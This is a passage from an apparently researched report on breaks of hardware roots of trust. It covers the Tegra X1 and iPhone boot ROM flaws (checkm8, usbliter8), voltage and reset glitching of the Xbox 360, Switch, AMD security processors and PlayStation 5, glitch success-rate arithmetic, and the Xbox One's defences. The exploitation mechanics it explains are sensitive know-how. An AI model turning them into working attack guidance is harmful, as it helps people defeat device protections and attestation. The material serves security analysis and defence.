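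Temkin and fail0verflow both had a competitor in mind, the modchip seller Team Xecuter, which was advertising a product for the Switch. Temkin believed the product used the same flaw or an equivalent one, and argued that the public was better off knowing what the sellers knew. On 23 April somebody leaked the flaw, and fail0verflow then released its own exploit before finishing the write-up.

The dates allow an unusually complete estimate of the time to public break. People started work at launch, so A − L was close to zero. They found the flaw about ten months later (F − A), and it became public three months after that (P − F).

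The discoveries were less independent than they look. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes the Tegra boot ROM code as secret, so hackers first had to extract a copy. Once several groups had copies, they were all searching the same short program for the same kind of mistake. The Tegra X1 had been on sale for about two years before the Switch appeared, and nobody had published this flaw in that time. As with the PlayStation 2's security chip, the delay seems to reflect a lack of interest. An organisation with a reason to attack Tegra chips in 2015 could probably have found the error then.

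fail0verflow mentions many other bugs in the same boot ROM, several of them found by more than one party. For example, when the chip wakes from deep sleep, the boot ROM restores memory settings that software saved earlier. Switchbrew explains that the boot ROM did not validate these settings, so an attacker who could alter them could make it write any value to any address. Hackers found this bug in 2017 and published it in December 2018. Exploiting it requires control of much of the system beforehand, so it is less useful than a flaw that needs only a cable.

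### What Nvidia and Nintendo could still change

Nvidia had foreseen that a boot ROM might contain mistakes, so Tegra chips can apply small corrections stored in fuses. Before selling the device, the manufacturer blows a final fuse that blocks further additions. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for consoles that people already owned. For new ones, the factory could add a correction that limits the size of replies, or Nvidia could change the boot ROM itself.

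Nintendo used a later version of the chip in a revised Switch, and Switchbrew lists that version as free of the flaw. *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, notes that owners of later models need a modchip, and modchips for the Switch rely on glitching. Nintendo had a weaker remedy for the older consoles. It could ban them from its online services if it detected that they had run unapproved software, as Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* pointed out at the time.

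Nvidia's next generation of chips, the T186, did not have the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the US government's entry for it, dates the affected processors to before 2016. So when Nintendo launched the Switch in 2017, the console used an older Nvidia design with a flaw that the newer one lacked. It is unclear whether Nvidia had noticed the flaw or had merely rewritten the USB code.

The flaw also affected products unrelated to games. Toradex, which sells computer modules for industrial equipment, listed four product lines with older Tegra chips as possibly affected and planned no action. Cisco (2018) released software updates for its Tegra X1 products that were meant to disable recovery mode permanently. This left the faulty code in the chip but removed the way to reach it. It is the closest thing to a repair of sold units in this case, but a device without a recovery mode may be impossible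 to rescue. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (2022) shows that the flaw can also be useful, by using it to revive a dead Shield TV.

### checkm8: an address that Apple forgot to clear

In September 2019 a hacker called axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of iPhones. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, it affects Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which were used in iPhones from the 4S of 2011 to the X of 2017. Zeus News estimated that hundreds of millions of vulnerable devices were still in use.

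The error is in the iPhone's recovery mode, called DFU. When the mode starts, the boot ROM reserves memory for incoming USB data, and when a transfer begins it records the address of that memory. If the connected computer breaks off the transfer and ends the session, the boot ROM releases the memory but keeps the address. In the next session it writes the computer's data to that address, although something else may now be stored there. Programmers call this a use-after-free. With careful preparation, an attacker can use it to overwrite an address that the processor will jump to.

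According to an analysis on Habr, axi0mX found the flaw in the summer of 2018 by comparing a test version of iBoot, the program that runs after the boot ROM, with an earlier version. The boot ROM and iBoot share most of their code, including the code for USB. Apple had evidently changed the faulty part of iBoot, which drew attention to the copy in the boot ROM that it could not update. A maker that reuses code this way must either leave a known flaw in its updatable software or point attackers to the same flaw in the boot ROM. axi0mX waited about a year before publishing.

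An attacker with checkm8 can run any software on the phone's main processor, whichever version of iOS is installed. The attack requires a cable, and its effect lasts only until the phone restarts. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* therefore describes it as a poor way to install malware, and adds that a thief without the PIN could not use it to steal the owner's data. The keys to that data are in the Secure Enclave, which starts separately. On the Switch, by contrast, control of the boot ROM gave access to most of the keys at once.

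### usbliter8: a controller that counts backwards

For almost seven years, the chips after the A11 had no public boot ROM break. On 18 June 2026, the European security firm Paradigm Shift published one for the A12 and A13, and for the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches. Its *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the break to the USB controller, a circuit Apple licenses from the chip designer Synopsys.

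Each USB request begins with a packet that should be exactly 8 bytes long. The controller writes these packets into memory one after another. After three it is supposed to go back to the start of the buffer, so it subtracts 3 × 8 = 24 from the address. But it also accepts shorter packets, and for these it advances the address by only 4 bytes each. If the address begins at a, three short packets and one step back leave it at

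a + 3 × 4 − 24 = a − 12

The next packets therefore go 12 bytes before the start of the buffer. Each repetition moves the address back another 12 bytes, until the attacker's data reaches something important.

Two other protections could have prevented this, and the A12 and A13 had neither. On the A11, Apple's software reset the address to its proper value after each packet, which hid the controller's mistake. From the A14 onwards, the DART, a circuit that can restrict which memory a peripheral can reach, appears to be set up correctly. On the A12 and A13, the boot ROM had the DART in bypass mode, so the controller could write over the boot ROM's working memory. Apple told SecurityWeek for *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones* that it had fixed the vulnerability in newer devices years before this research. Apple may have known about the controller's mistake,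 or it may only have tightened the DART setting as a precaution.

On the A12, the attackers could overwrite a return address on the stack, much as on the Switch. The A13 was harder to attack because it attaches a cryptographic tag to return addresses on the stack, and its boot ROM verifies checksums on parts of its memory. Paradigm Shift first had to corrupt other data in several steps and disable part of the chip's response to errors. The safeguards that Nvidia left out of the Tegra would probably have delayed the Switch's attackers too, but a skilled team got past Apple's version.

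usbliter8 gives an attacker roughly what checkm8 did: unsigned software on the main processor, by cable, with no possible patch. Apple stressed that it does not give direct access to files, photos or messages. Paradigm Shift agreed that the Secure Enclave itself is unaffected but warned that the exploit makes further attacks on it possible. Forensic firms were quick to take an interest. By 15 July, less than a month after publication, the company behind Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) was working with the exploit on the A12. It already used checkm8 in software that extracts data from phones.

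Paradigm Shift told Apple about the flaw before publishing and, according to 9to5Mac, thanked the company for its cooperation. Anyone who found the flaw earlier may have kept it secret.

### How old the chips were

The table counts from the first iPhone with each chip, and for the Tegra X1 from both the chip's first product and the Switch.

| Chip | Device and year of release | Flaw published | Age at publication |
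|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 | Shield TV, 2015 | April 2018 | About 3 years |
| Tegra X1 | Switch, 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months |
| A5 | iPhone 4S, 2011 | September 2019 | 8 years |
| A6 | iPhone 5, 2012 | September 2019 | 7 years |
| A7 | iPhone 5s, 2013 | September 2019 | 6 years |
| A8 | iPhone 6, 2014 | September 2019 | 5 years |
| A9 | iPhone 6s, 2015 | September 2019 | 4 years |
| A10 | iPhone 7, 2016 | September 2019 | 3 years |
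| A11 | iPhone 8, 2017 | September 2019 | 2 years |
| A12 | iPhone XS, 2018 | June 2026 | 7 years 9 months |
| A13 | iPhone 11, 2019 | June 2026 | 6 years 9 months |

These rows represent only three discoveries. The A11 contained the same mistake as the A5 and came out six years later, so its shorter time does not mean it was less resistant. Apple sold phones with the checkm8 flaw for almost seven years before axi0mX found it, and that is a better measure of how hard the flaw was to find than the two years for the A11. A new chip with old code in its boot ROM may have a flaw that somebody already knows, so if a chip has to last ten years, the age of the code matters as well as the age of the silicon.

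All three flaws were small errors with large effects. Nvidia's code used the wrong number for a length, Apple's code failed to clear an address, and the Synopsys controller subtracted a fixed amount from an address when it should have reset it to a fixed value. Each was a class break, and owners could fully fix the problem only by buying newer hardware.

### What review or proof would have caught

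A boot ROM is short enough to review line by line or to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that the program meets a written specification for every possible input. Either method should have caught the Tegra flaw. An attempt to prove that every copy fits its destination would have failed at the faulty line. Even a simple test would have found the flaw. Temkin checks whether a chip is vulnerable by sending one oversized request and seeing whether the reply is longer than two bytes.

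The checkm8 flaw is harder to find by reading the code. Recording an address and releasing memory at the end of a session are each reasonable. A reader would notice the error only by following a transfer that starts, is interrupted, and leaves its address in place for a second session. A proof of memory safety that covered repeated sessions and interrupted transfers would have caught it. Apple's engineers had evidently changed the code in iBoot by 2018, but by then the flawed code was in seven generations of chips.

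Verifying Apple's software would probably not have revealed usbliter8, because a proof would have to rest on an assumption about the hardware, most naturally that a USB controller writes only inside its assigned buffer. To find the error, Apple would have had to verify the controller's circuit as well, or test it with packets that the USB standard forbids. Apple could have stopped the attack more simply by having the boot ROM restrict every peripheral to its own area of memory. A faulty controller can then do much less damage, even if nobody knows about the fault.

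Memory safety alone does not make a boot ROM secure. Before deep sleep, the Tegra X1 saves the state of its encryption hardware in encrypted form. On waking, the boot ROM checks only the last block of this data, according to Switchbrew, so an attacker can alter the rest and eventually extract keys. Microsoft had made much the same mistake on the first Xbox when it checked only the last four bytes of the loader. Code with no memory errors can carry out such a check as specified and still be insecure because the designers specified the wrong check. Every proof about software also depends on the processor executing the instructions as written, which glitching prevents.

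Checking code for errors takes less work now than when Nvidia and Apple designed these chips. In October 2026 the programmer Sammy Hajhamid used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to search a programming game for errors. Codex found a length check that two large numbers could pass because their sum wrapped round to a negative value (Hajhamid 2026, *jailbreaking the switch 2*). A chip designer can use the same tools, but only until the boot ROM goes to manufacture, while attackers can keep applying better tools to the finished code for as long as the chip is in use.

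### The Switch 2 and later iPhones

Hajhamid attacked the Switch 2, which Nintendo launched in June 2025. The attack took about two weeks of substantial effort and began in a game for the first Switch that also runs on the new console. Hajhamid chose an older game partly because hackers had already broken the first Switch's root of trust, which made it possible to decrypt the game and read its code. The break of the first Switch therefore made the Switch 2 easier to attack, even though the new console has a different chip.

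The attack used only software and did not reach the boot ROM. Nintendo closed it with an update by 10 November, about three weeks after Hajhamid published (Walker, 2026, *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*). Walker expects hackers to succeed again eventually but thinks it could take many years. Switchbrew's list, which covers both consoles, named no boot ROM flaw for the Switch 2 in July 2026, and no public break of its boot ROM was known by December, eighteen months after launch.

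Apple's A14 and later chips also had no known public boot ROM break by December 2026. The A14 first appeared in an iPhone in October 2020, so it had lasted more than six years. The A12 had also gone six years without a public break by September 2024. Paradigm Shift believes the mistake is inherent in the USB controller, so newer chips may still contain it and depend on the DART to make it harmless.

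## Glitching: the Xbox 360, later Switch consoles and the PlayStation 5

A boot ROM with no programming errors can still run an attacker's software. A processor follows its program reliably only while its power supply and clock stay within certain limits, and someone with physical access to the device can push them outside those limits for a tiny fraction of a second. Hackers used this technique, called glitching, to run their own software on the Xbox 360 in 2011. Modchip sellers later used it on Switch consoles that had a corrected boot ROM, and researchers used it on the family of AMD security processors found in the PlayStation 5.

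### Why a voltage drop corrupts an instruction

A processor works in steps, and its clock sets the pace. Between two ticks, signals pass through a network of logic gates that calculates a result. At the next tick, small storage cells called flip-flops capture whatever value has reached them. The value has to arrive slightly before the tick, by a margin called the set-up time. So for every path through the chip,

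path delay + set-up time ≤ clock period

Suppose the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, the slowest path takes 8 and the set-up time is 1. That adds up to 9, leaving 1 nanosecond to spare. Transistors drive signals more weakly at a lower voltage, as *GlitchLab* (2026) explains, so a brief drop in the supply voltage slows the signals down. If the path now takes 10 nanoseconds, the total is 11, and the flip-flop captures an old or half-finished value. A clock tick that comes too early has the same effect. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) cites experiments in which voltage and clock glitches produced identical faults. A strong electromagnetic pulse from a coil near the chip probably works much the same way, whereas a laser flips individual bits directly.

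If the wrong value is part of an instruction, the processor carries out a different instruction. Sometimes the altered instruction has no effect, and the program continues as if the processor had skipped the original. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) notes that it is generally difficult to find out exactly why a fault succeeded. Attackers don't need to know the reason as long as they can see that the fault worked.

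Sony's handheld console, the PlayStation Vita, shows that correct code does not protect against glitching. Its boot code correctly checked the size of the next program before loading it, whereas Nvidia had applied such a limit too late on the Switch. According to yifan.lu's *Glitching a $20k Piece of History*, hackers supplied an oversized program and glitched the processor as it made the check. The program then overran its buffer and overwrote the code that was running. The glitch caused a buffer overflow in code written to prevent one, which fits the title of the hackers' paper, *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching* (2019).

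Moving such checks from software into the processor doesn't solve the problem. In the CHERI design, the hardware checks that each memory access stays within permitted bounds. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), which studies the design in emulation, points out that this check is a separate operation before the access. A fault that disrupts only the check lets the access go ahead.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

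Most glitches fail. A weak one changes nothing, a strong one crashes the chip, and many of those in between cause errors that are no use to anyone. The attacker then restarts the device and tries again. If each try succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries needed is

1/p

and the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each glitch attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of succeeding is 63% within 1,000 attempts and about 95% within 3,000. At three seconds each, 3,000 attempts take two and a half hours, and a cheap circuit can run them unattended. These figures assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next.

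The success rate a glitch needs depends on what the attacker wants. A modchip has to succeed every time the owner switches on the console, and nobody would buy one that took an hour, whereas someone who wants to read a key out of a chip needs to succeed only once.

The attacker first has to find a combination of glitch timing, depth and length that works. That search can take far longer than the attack itself, but once somebody has published the result for a console model, others can start from it.

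### Xbox 360: a comparison that came out equal

Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in November 2005. By 2011, every known way of running unapproved programs on it depended on an error in two old versions of its system software, and updated consoles would not load either version. According to lecture slides from the University of Arizona, three years passed without a major exploit, and most people in the hacking community thought a glitch would be too difficult or expensive. The hacker GliGli, working with another called Tiros, tried one anyway, and All Global News' *Xbox 360 Hack* (2011) reported their attack on 29 August 2011, almost six years after the launch.

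They disturbed the reset line, a wire that restarts the processor. A normal reset signal clears the whole processor. GliGli found that an extremely short one does not restart it but makes it carry out some instructions wrongly. Free60's *Reset Glitch Hack*, the hackers' own account, describes the attack in three steps:

1. The hackers replace one of the loaders in the console's flash memory with their own. Its hash is wrong, so the loader before it should reject it.
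2. As that earlier loader prepares to compare the two hashes, an added circuit slows the processor down, on the original model by a factor of more than a hundred. Each instruction now lasts much longer, which makes a chosen moment easier to hit.
3. During the comparison, the circuit sends the short reset pulse. With luck the comparison routine reports no differences, and the console runs the hackers' loader.

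The account does not explain why the pulse makes this result more likely. A plausible reason is that such routines usually return zero for a match, and a partial reset would tend to leave zeros behind.

The pulse worked on about one try in four, so ten tries gave about a 94% chance of at least one success. An unmodified console stops after five failed starts, so the hackers also altered the software on its power controller to keep restarting the console until the glitch worked. On the original model, this usually took less than thirty seconds.

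The slimmer model of 2010 posed another problem, because Microsoft had encrypted the loader that the hackers wanted to replace, using a key that differed from console to console. The cipher was RC4, as on the first Xbox. Anyone who knows both an original byte p and its encrypted form c can therefore calculate the key byte

k = c XOR p

and use it to encrypt a different byte. The hackers had unencrypted loaders from older consoles and guessed that the new one began with the same bytes. They were right. This let them insert a tiny program that read out the console's key, and with the key they could decrypt the rest. The encryption hid the loader but did nothing to prevent changes to it. Only the hash comparison did that, and they could glitch the comparison.

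Microsoft could not fix the vulnerability with an update. The slim model's first loader did not check the fuses that record which versions the console should reject, so a hacker could always reinstall an old version. An update did make the original model's start-up more like the slim model's, which forced owners of the original to use a less reliable form of the attack. According to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, this form was the only option for almost six years and could take several minutes to start a console. It slowed the processor only about threefold, and the slowed clock was unsteady, which disrupted the attack's timing.

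Buyers put up with the wait. The circuit needed only a cheap programmable chip, and Chinese manufacturers undercut the established modchip seller, Team Xecuter. Demand was so high that one version of the chip sold out, and some manufacturers hid a different version under double-sided tape and glued a plastic imitation of the usual one on top.

The attack kept improving long after Microsoft stopped changing the hardware. After leaked circuit diagrams revealed a way to slow the slim model by a factor of several hundred, hobbyists got it to start almost immediately. The researcher behind the Positive Labs article, who had returned to the subject in 2021, then made the attack work without a modchip. The console's power controller can pulse the reset line itself, and the console doesn't check a signature on that controller's software. The success rate at publication therefore reflected the attackers'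 skill in 2011, and the same silicon was much easier to glitch ten years later.

### Switch consoles with a corrected boot ROM

The original Switch's boot ROM flaw could be exploited with only a cable. Nintendo fixed it in the revised consoles it introduced in 2019, but within about a year Team Xecuter was selling modchips for them at some tens of dollars each. The modchip briefly disturbs the main chip's supply voltage while the boot ROM is checking the first loader. An attack on the revised consoles therefore required a modchip and some delicate soldering, so casual users could no longer unlock their consoles in a few minutes.

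In October 2020 US prosecutors announced charges against three of the group's leaders. One of them, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Modchips remained available because other manufacturers sold copies and hobbyists later published a design that runs on a microcontroller costing a few dollars.

### AMD's security processor: minutes per success

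AMD has built a security processor into its chips since 2013. In its server chips, this processor holds the keys for SEV, a feature that encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine so that data centre staff cannot read it. The processor also signs attestations, which customers can use to check that their software is running on a genuine AMD chip with the encryption on.

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked this processor on three generations of server chips. Its boot ROM reads a public key from a flash memory chip on the circuit board and compares the key's hash with a value stored in the ROM. If they match, the processor uses that key to verify the software it loads next. The researchers put their own public key in the flash memory, signed their own software with the matching private key, and glitched the comparison so that the boot ROM accepted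 their key. Every later signature check then worked as designed and accepted their software.

They did this without seeing the boot ROM's code. They recorded the traffic to the flash memory, noticed a pause after the chip had read the key, and inferred that the chip was checking the key during that pause. If the traffic resumed after a glitch, the chip had accepted the key; otherwise, their circuit reset the chip and tried again. They lowered the voltage by sending false commands to the chip's voltage regulator, which normally takes its commands from the chip itself. The equipment was a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12.

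Each try took 3.14 seconds. On each chip, an automated search found a first success in less than six hours. The researchers then narrowed down the settings. The table shows their results with the final settings. The last column is the average number of tries, 1/p, multiplied by 3.14 seconds.

| Generation | Successes and tries | Success rate | Average wait reported | Wait implied by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
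| Zen 1 | 36 in 18,309 | 0.197% | 13.5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Zen 2 | 6 in 3,467 | 0.173% | Between the other two | 30 minutes |
| Zen 3 | 6 in 4,653 | 0.129% | 46.5 minutes | 41 minutes |

For Zen 1, the reported wait is half what the success rate implies. Buhren and Krachenfels don't explain the difference, but they warn that successes were not spread evenly over time, so p was not constant and the simple formula is only a rough guide. Six successes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. By either figure, the wait was under an hour on each generation.

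Once their software was running, the researchers read the secrets the chip uses to make its signing keys. With these they could produce valid attestations for a machine with no protection.

AMD had prepared for stolen keys. In its latest scheme, the signing key depends on a secret in the chip's fuses and on the version numbers of the chip's software, so every update produces a new key and customers can refuse the old one. To get the value for version v of a component, the chip hashes the secret 255 − v times. Version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes. One more hash gives the value for version 9, but nobody can reverse a hash to get the value for version 11. The researchers labelled their own software version 255, the highest possible. The boot ROM accepted the label and derived the secrets for that version, which let the researchers calculate the chip's signing keys for every version, including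 those AMD had not yet released.

### AMD's position on physical attacks

AMD replied that the attack had little practical importance because it requires physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers* reports that Buhren disagreed, pointing out that nobody has to tamper with a machine in the data centre. The attacker can buy a suitable AMD chip, extract its key at home, and use the key to deceive customers elsewhere. Buhren is right about attestation, because the key need not come from the chip that the customer is relying on.

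In 2023 researchers used the attack on ordinary PCs. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, they needed about $200 of parts and several hours with a computer to extract secrets that protect encrypted disks. The attack worked on Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips. AMD rated the vulnerability high in severity in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, which also lists Zen 1 as affected.

Researchers then reported running their own code on the security processor of a newer chip, the Zen 4 Ryzen 8600G, again by using voltage glitches. AMD published a bulletin on 12 August 2025. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025) summarises AMD's position that the attack is outside its threat model, the list of attacks it designs against. AMD's *Security is a Priority*, an index of its security bulletins, shows no entry in the standard vulnerability catalogue for this attack,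 although the similar 2023 attack received one.

AMD has not been entirely consistent about physical attacks. In October 2025, it ruled out any fix for an attack on the memory connection because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*). In December, it released updates against another attack that needs physical access, calling them a defence-in-depth measure (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards. But if one state relies on attestations from chips that another state keeps, the main attacker is the state keeping the chips, and AMD has chosen not to design against attackers with physical access.

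### PlayStation 5: a talk and a set of keys

Sony launched the PlayStation 5 in November 2020 with a custom AMD chip that contains one of these security processors. For the console's first five years, hackers attacked it mainly through its software, using exploits for the operating system's core and, on early software versions, the hypervisor.

In *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025, the hacker tihmstar described an attack on the security processor itself. He wanted to play custom songs in a virtual reality game and had lost patience with the hypervisor and other software defences. As a cheap substitute for the console, he used a desktop PC board. Some PlayStation 5 chips made with a faulty graphics section are used on these boards with that section disabled. Broken boards are cheap on eBay, so he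 could afford to ruin a few.

He set out to glitch the chip, but errors in its software stopped his first attempts, and investigating them led him to more. By the time of the talk he had at least six bugs that no update can fix, and had run code at the highest privilege level of the chip's most secure core. King of Computer Media's *German security researchers have successfully bypassed the PS5’s security mechanisms* (2026) describes one of the bugs. The chip reads a loader from flash memory twice, first to copy it and then to verify it, so a circuit that switches the contents between the two reads can get unverified code accepted.

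King of Computer Media also credits tihmstar with running custom code and custom songs on a retail PlayStation 5. In his own summary, however, tihmstar says that some of the findings do not carry over to the console and that he had not yet reached his goal. His account is the better evidence, and by that account the talk did not demonstrate a break of the retail console's boot ROM.

On 31 December 2025, within days of the talk, somebody published what appeared to be the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys. Notebookcheck reports that they spread quickly through forums and wikis. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, which treats the leak as alleged, explains that the keys would let hackers decrypt the console's bootloader and study it for mistakes. To make the console accept an altered bootloader, they would still need to sign it, and a console can check signatures with a public key,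 without storing the private key used to sign. On the PlayStation 3, fail0verflow could decrypt Sony's software before it could sign any, and got the signing key only because of the repeated random number. The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), on which other outlets relied, therefore goes too far in claiming that whoever has the PlayStation 5 keys effectively owns the hardware.

The leak is still useful to attackers, because anyone planning a glitch can read the code to find which comparison to target and roughly when it happens. Sony can put new keys in future chips, but it cannot change the keys in consoles already sold.

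The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the talk and the leak are connected. Tom's Hardware mentions neither tihmstar nor how anyone could have extracted the keys. Several people may have been working on the same chip, as happened with the Switch. Someone could also have extracted the keys long before they were published.

### What countermeasures add to the attacker's work

A chip can watch for glitches, make them hard to time, or arrange its checks so that one mistake is not enough.

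Smartcards often have circuits that monitor the supply voltage and shut the card down if it moves too far. For larger chips, Buhren and Krachenfels consider a similar idea from Nvidia promising, in which sections of the chip with separate power supplies monitor one another. They caution that some glitch shapes may cause errors without triggering a particular detector. Protecting the commands to the voltage regulator would help little because an attacker can replace the regulator. Even if the regulator is moved inside the chip, an attacker can still use electromagnetic pulses. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) proposes sensors spread across the chip that look for late signals. The paper notes that some electromagnetic interference is harder to detect because it disturbs the voltage so little.

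A public challenge tested the glitch detectors in the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, by offering a reward to anyone who defeated the chip's protection. *39c3*, an attendee's notes on the Hamburg congress, lists five successful attacks. One used two glitches, one used a laser, and another used a focused ion beam to read a 16-byte secret from the chip's permanent memory. The detectors stopped the simplest attacks, but people with better equipment or more patience still defeated the protection.

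The attacker also has to find the right moment to glitch. When yifan.lu attacked a rare prototype of the Vita, that moment lay somewhere within 22 milliseconds, which meant about 814,000 possible timings. The console took 45 seconds to start, so trying each timing once would have taken more than a year. After a failed load, the console also waited for a random time of up to 4 milliseconds. This obscured what had gone wrong, but it came after the step he was attacking and so did not change the timing he needed. He narrowed the search by changing one word of the program in memory at different moments and observing whether the boot code read the old word or the new one. This showed him when the boot code read each part of the file and cut the search to 400 timings, or about five hours.

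A random delay immediately before the check is more effective. If the check can fall at any of 100 equally likely moments, a glitch at a fixed time hits it once in 100 tries, and p falls to a hundredth of its former value. Repeating the check has a larger effect, because the attacker must now succeed twice in the same start. If the two glitches are independent, the chance is p². Take the success rate for Zen 3, 0.129%, and the same 3.14 seconds per try:

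| Defence | Chance per try | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 775 | 41 minutes |
| Two checks | 1 in 600,000 | 22 days |
| Two checks, each after a random delay with 100 possible values | 1 in 6 billion | 600 years |

These figures are calculated, and a real chip would probably hold out for less time. The attacker may be able to recognise the moment of the check from the chip's power use, which cancels the random delay. If the first glitch has a visible effect, the attacker can perfect it before attempting the second. Hobbyists can produce pairs of glitches, and according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, the attack on that console's boot ROM used a pair. If a key from any one chip is enough, an attacker with the money to run a thousand boards at once can also cut 600 years to about seven months.

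## The Xbox One: designed against its owner, broken after twelve years

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, two years after GliGli and Tiros had glitched the Xbox 360. Nobody published a defeat of its boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack he called Bliss at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse. In the meantime, Dave Weston, then Microsoft's director of operating system security, had called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", a remark quoted in OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally*.

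### A budget of ten games

According to Microsoft's *Portrait of Tony Chen*, Chen helped build the company's online gaming service, then moved to console security in 2011 and worked with AMD on the Xbox One's chip. He explained the design at two conferences in October 2019. Microsoft's *Time for day 2 of briefings at BlueHat Seattle!* (2019) dates the second talk to 24 October. The material was six years old by then, but no public audience had seen it.

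Chen's target, that an attack should cost more than ten games or about $600, makes most sense as a price per console. An owner who wants free games compares the cost of the attack with the cost of buying the games. If it costs D to develop an attack, N owners use it, and each of them then spends c on parts and labour, the price per console is

D/N + c

A maker can raise D, the cost of developing an attack, by making the chip hard to study. It can raise c, the cost of applying the attack to one console, by making each console hard to alter. But the development cost per console falls as more people use the attack. If D is $500,000, it adds $500 per console for 1,000 users and $5 for 100,000. The defence against a popular attack therefore depends almost entirely on c.

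3mdeb reports that Chen's team trusted only the main chip because it thought altering a circuit with 28-nanometre features would be uneconomic. An owner can replace the flash memory, the disk drives or the main memory with circuits that imitate them. When a game loads, the chip decrypts it, then encrypts it again under a different key before storing it in main memory. Most of the system software sits in read-only files that the console checks at start-up. An update replaces these files whole, and switching the console off and on returns it to a known state.

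Chen also described people who bought several consoles, stripped a chip layer by layer, and worked out where to drill into it to disable its protection. 3mdeb's notes present this as a successful attack on the Xbox One's defences. Chen more likely meant the Xbox 360, because his summary of the talk called the Xbox One uncracked. A commenter in crtasm's Hacker News thread, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, also recalls an Xbox 360 attack that involved drilling into a chip to a precise depth. If Chen did mean the Xbox 360, Microsoft already knew that some customers would destroy a few chips to learn how to defeat the rest.

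### Keys that exist for one stage

The Xbox One's security processor is a small Arm processor with its own encryption circuits, in a corner of the main chip. It starts first, then reads the early start-up programs, decrypts them and places them in memory before letting the main processor run. It also records a hash of each stage and uses fuses to reject old versions.

The processor can read the console's global key only while the boot ROM is running. Each later key is available only during the stage that needs it. Gaasedelen's summary of his talk, in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes a "morphing key tree" in which every layer has its own protection, and someone who breaks one version of a layer still cannot decrypt the next version.

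3mdeb compares this to RIoT, a Microsoft design for small connected devices. In designs of this kind, each stage has a key k. It combines this key with the hash of the next program, m, and passes on only the result:

k₂ = H(k₁, H(m₂))

The stage then erases k₁. If an attacker alters the next program, its hash changes, so it receives a different key, which cannot decrypt anything that follows. The same rule helps when Microsoft repairs a flaw. An attacker may have taken k₂ from the faulty version, but the repaired version has a new hash and so a new key, which cannot be calculated without k₁.

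Because the weakness is at the root, anyone who has the first key can calculate all the later ones, including those for software Microsoft has not written yet. The researchers who glitched AMD's server chips likewise calculated signing keys for future versions. According to The CyberSec Guru, Chen said that a bug in the boot ROM was the only software mistake Microsoft could not recover from.

### Whether the PlayStation 4 was also uncracked

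Chen claimed in 2019 that hackers had not cracked the PlayStation 4. This was wrong by the lowest of the four standards set out earlier, running your own code on old firmware. Hackers had already published exploits for the core of the console's operating system, and people who hadn't installed the latest updates used these exploits to play copied games. The claim is defensible only for a fully updated PlayStation 4.

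Chen's claim is better supported for the Xbox One. The first comparable event was a 2024 software exploit. One of its developers, landr0id, does not consider it a proper hack because it never reached the host operating system, which manages the others. The boot ROM remained unbroken until March 2026, about twelve years and four months after launch.

### A boot ROM with no known bugs

Most of what follows about Bliss comes from second-hand accounts of Gaasedelen's talk. The CyberSec Guru gives the most detail, and Semiconductor Engineering agrees with it on the main points.

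CPU or firmware suppliers normally write the earliest start-up code, but Microsoft wrote the Xbox One's itself, according to Mike Hearn, who summarised the talk in the Hacker News thread. The 19-kilobyte program runs once, in a straight line, and does little beyond preparing the chip and loading the next program. Nobody has reported a programming error in it.

Microsoft also removed what had made the Xbox 360 easy to glitch. The Xbox One has no working debug port and no reset pin that an attacker can use, and nobody can slow its clock from outside. The Xbox 360 had also sent out status codes as it started, which showed hackers how far the startup had got. The Xbox One's boot ROM can still produce these codes, but fuses switch them off.

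The boot ROM pauses 37 times for random periods. It executes roughly 300,000 instructions, about half of which only add delay. Extra bits stored with each instruction show whether it changed between the ROM and the processor. At 13 checkpoints, the program updates a running hash of the steps it has completed, and it resets the chip if a step is missing.

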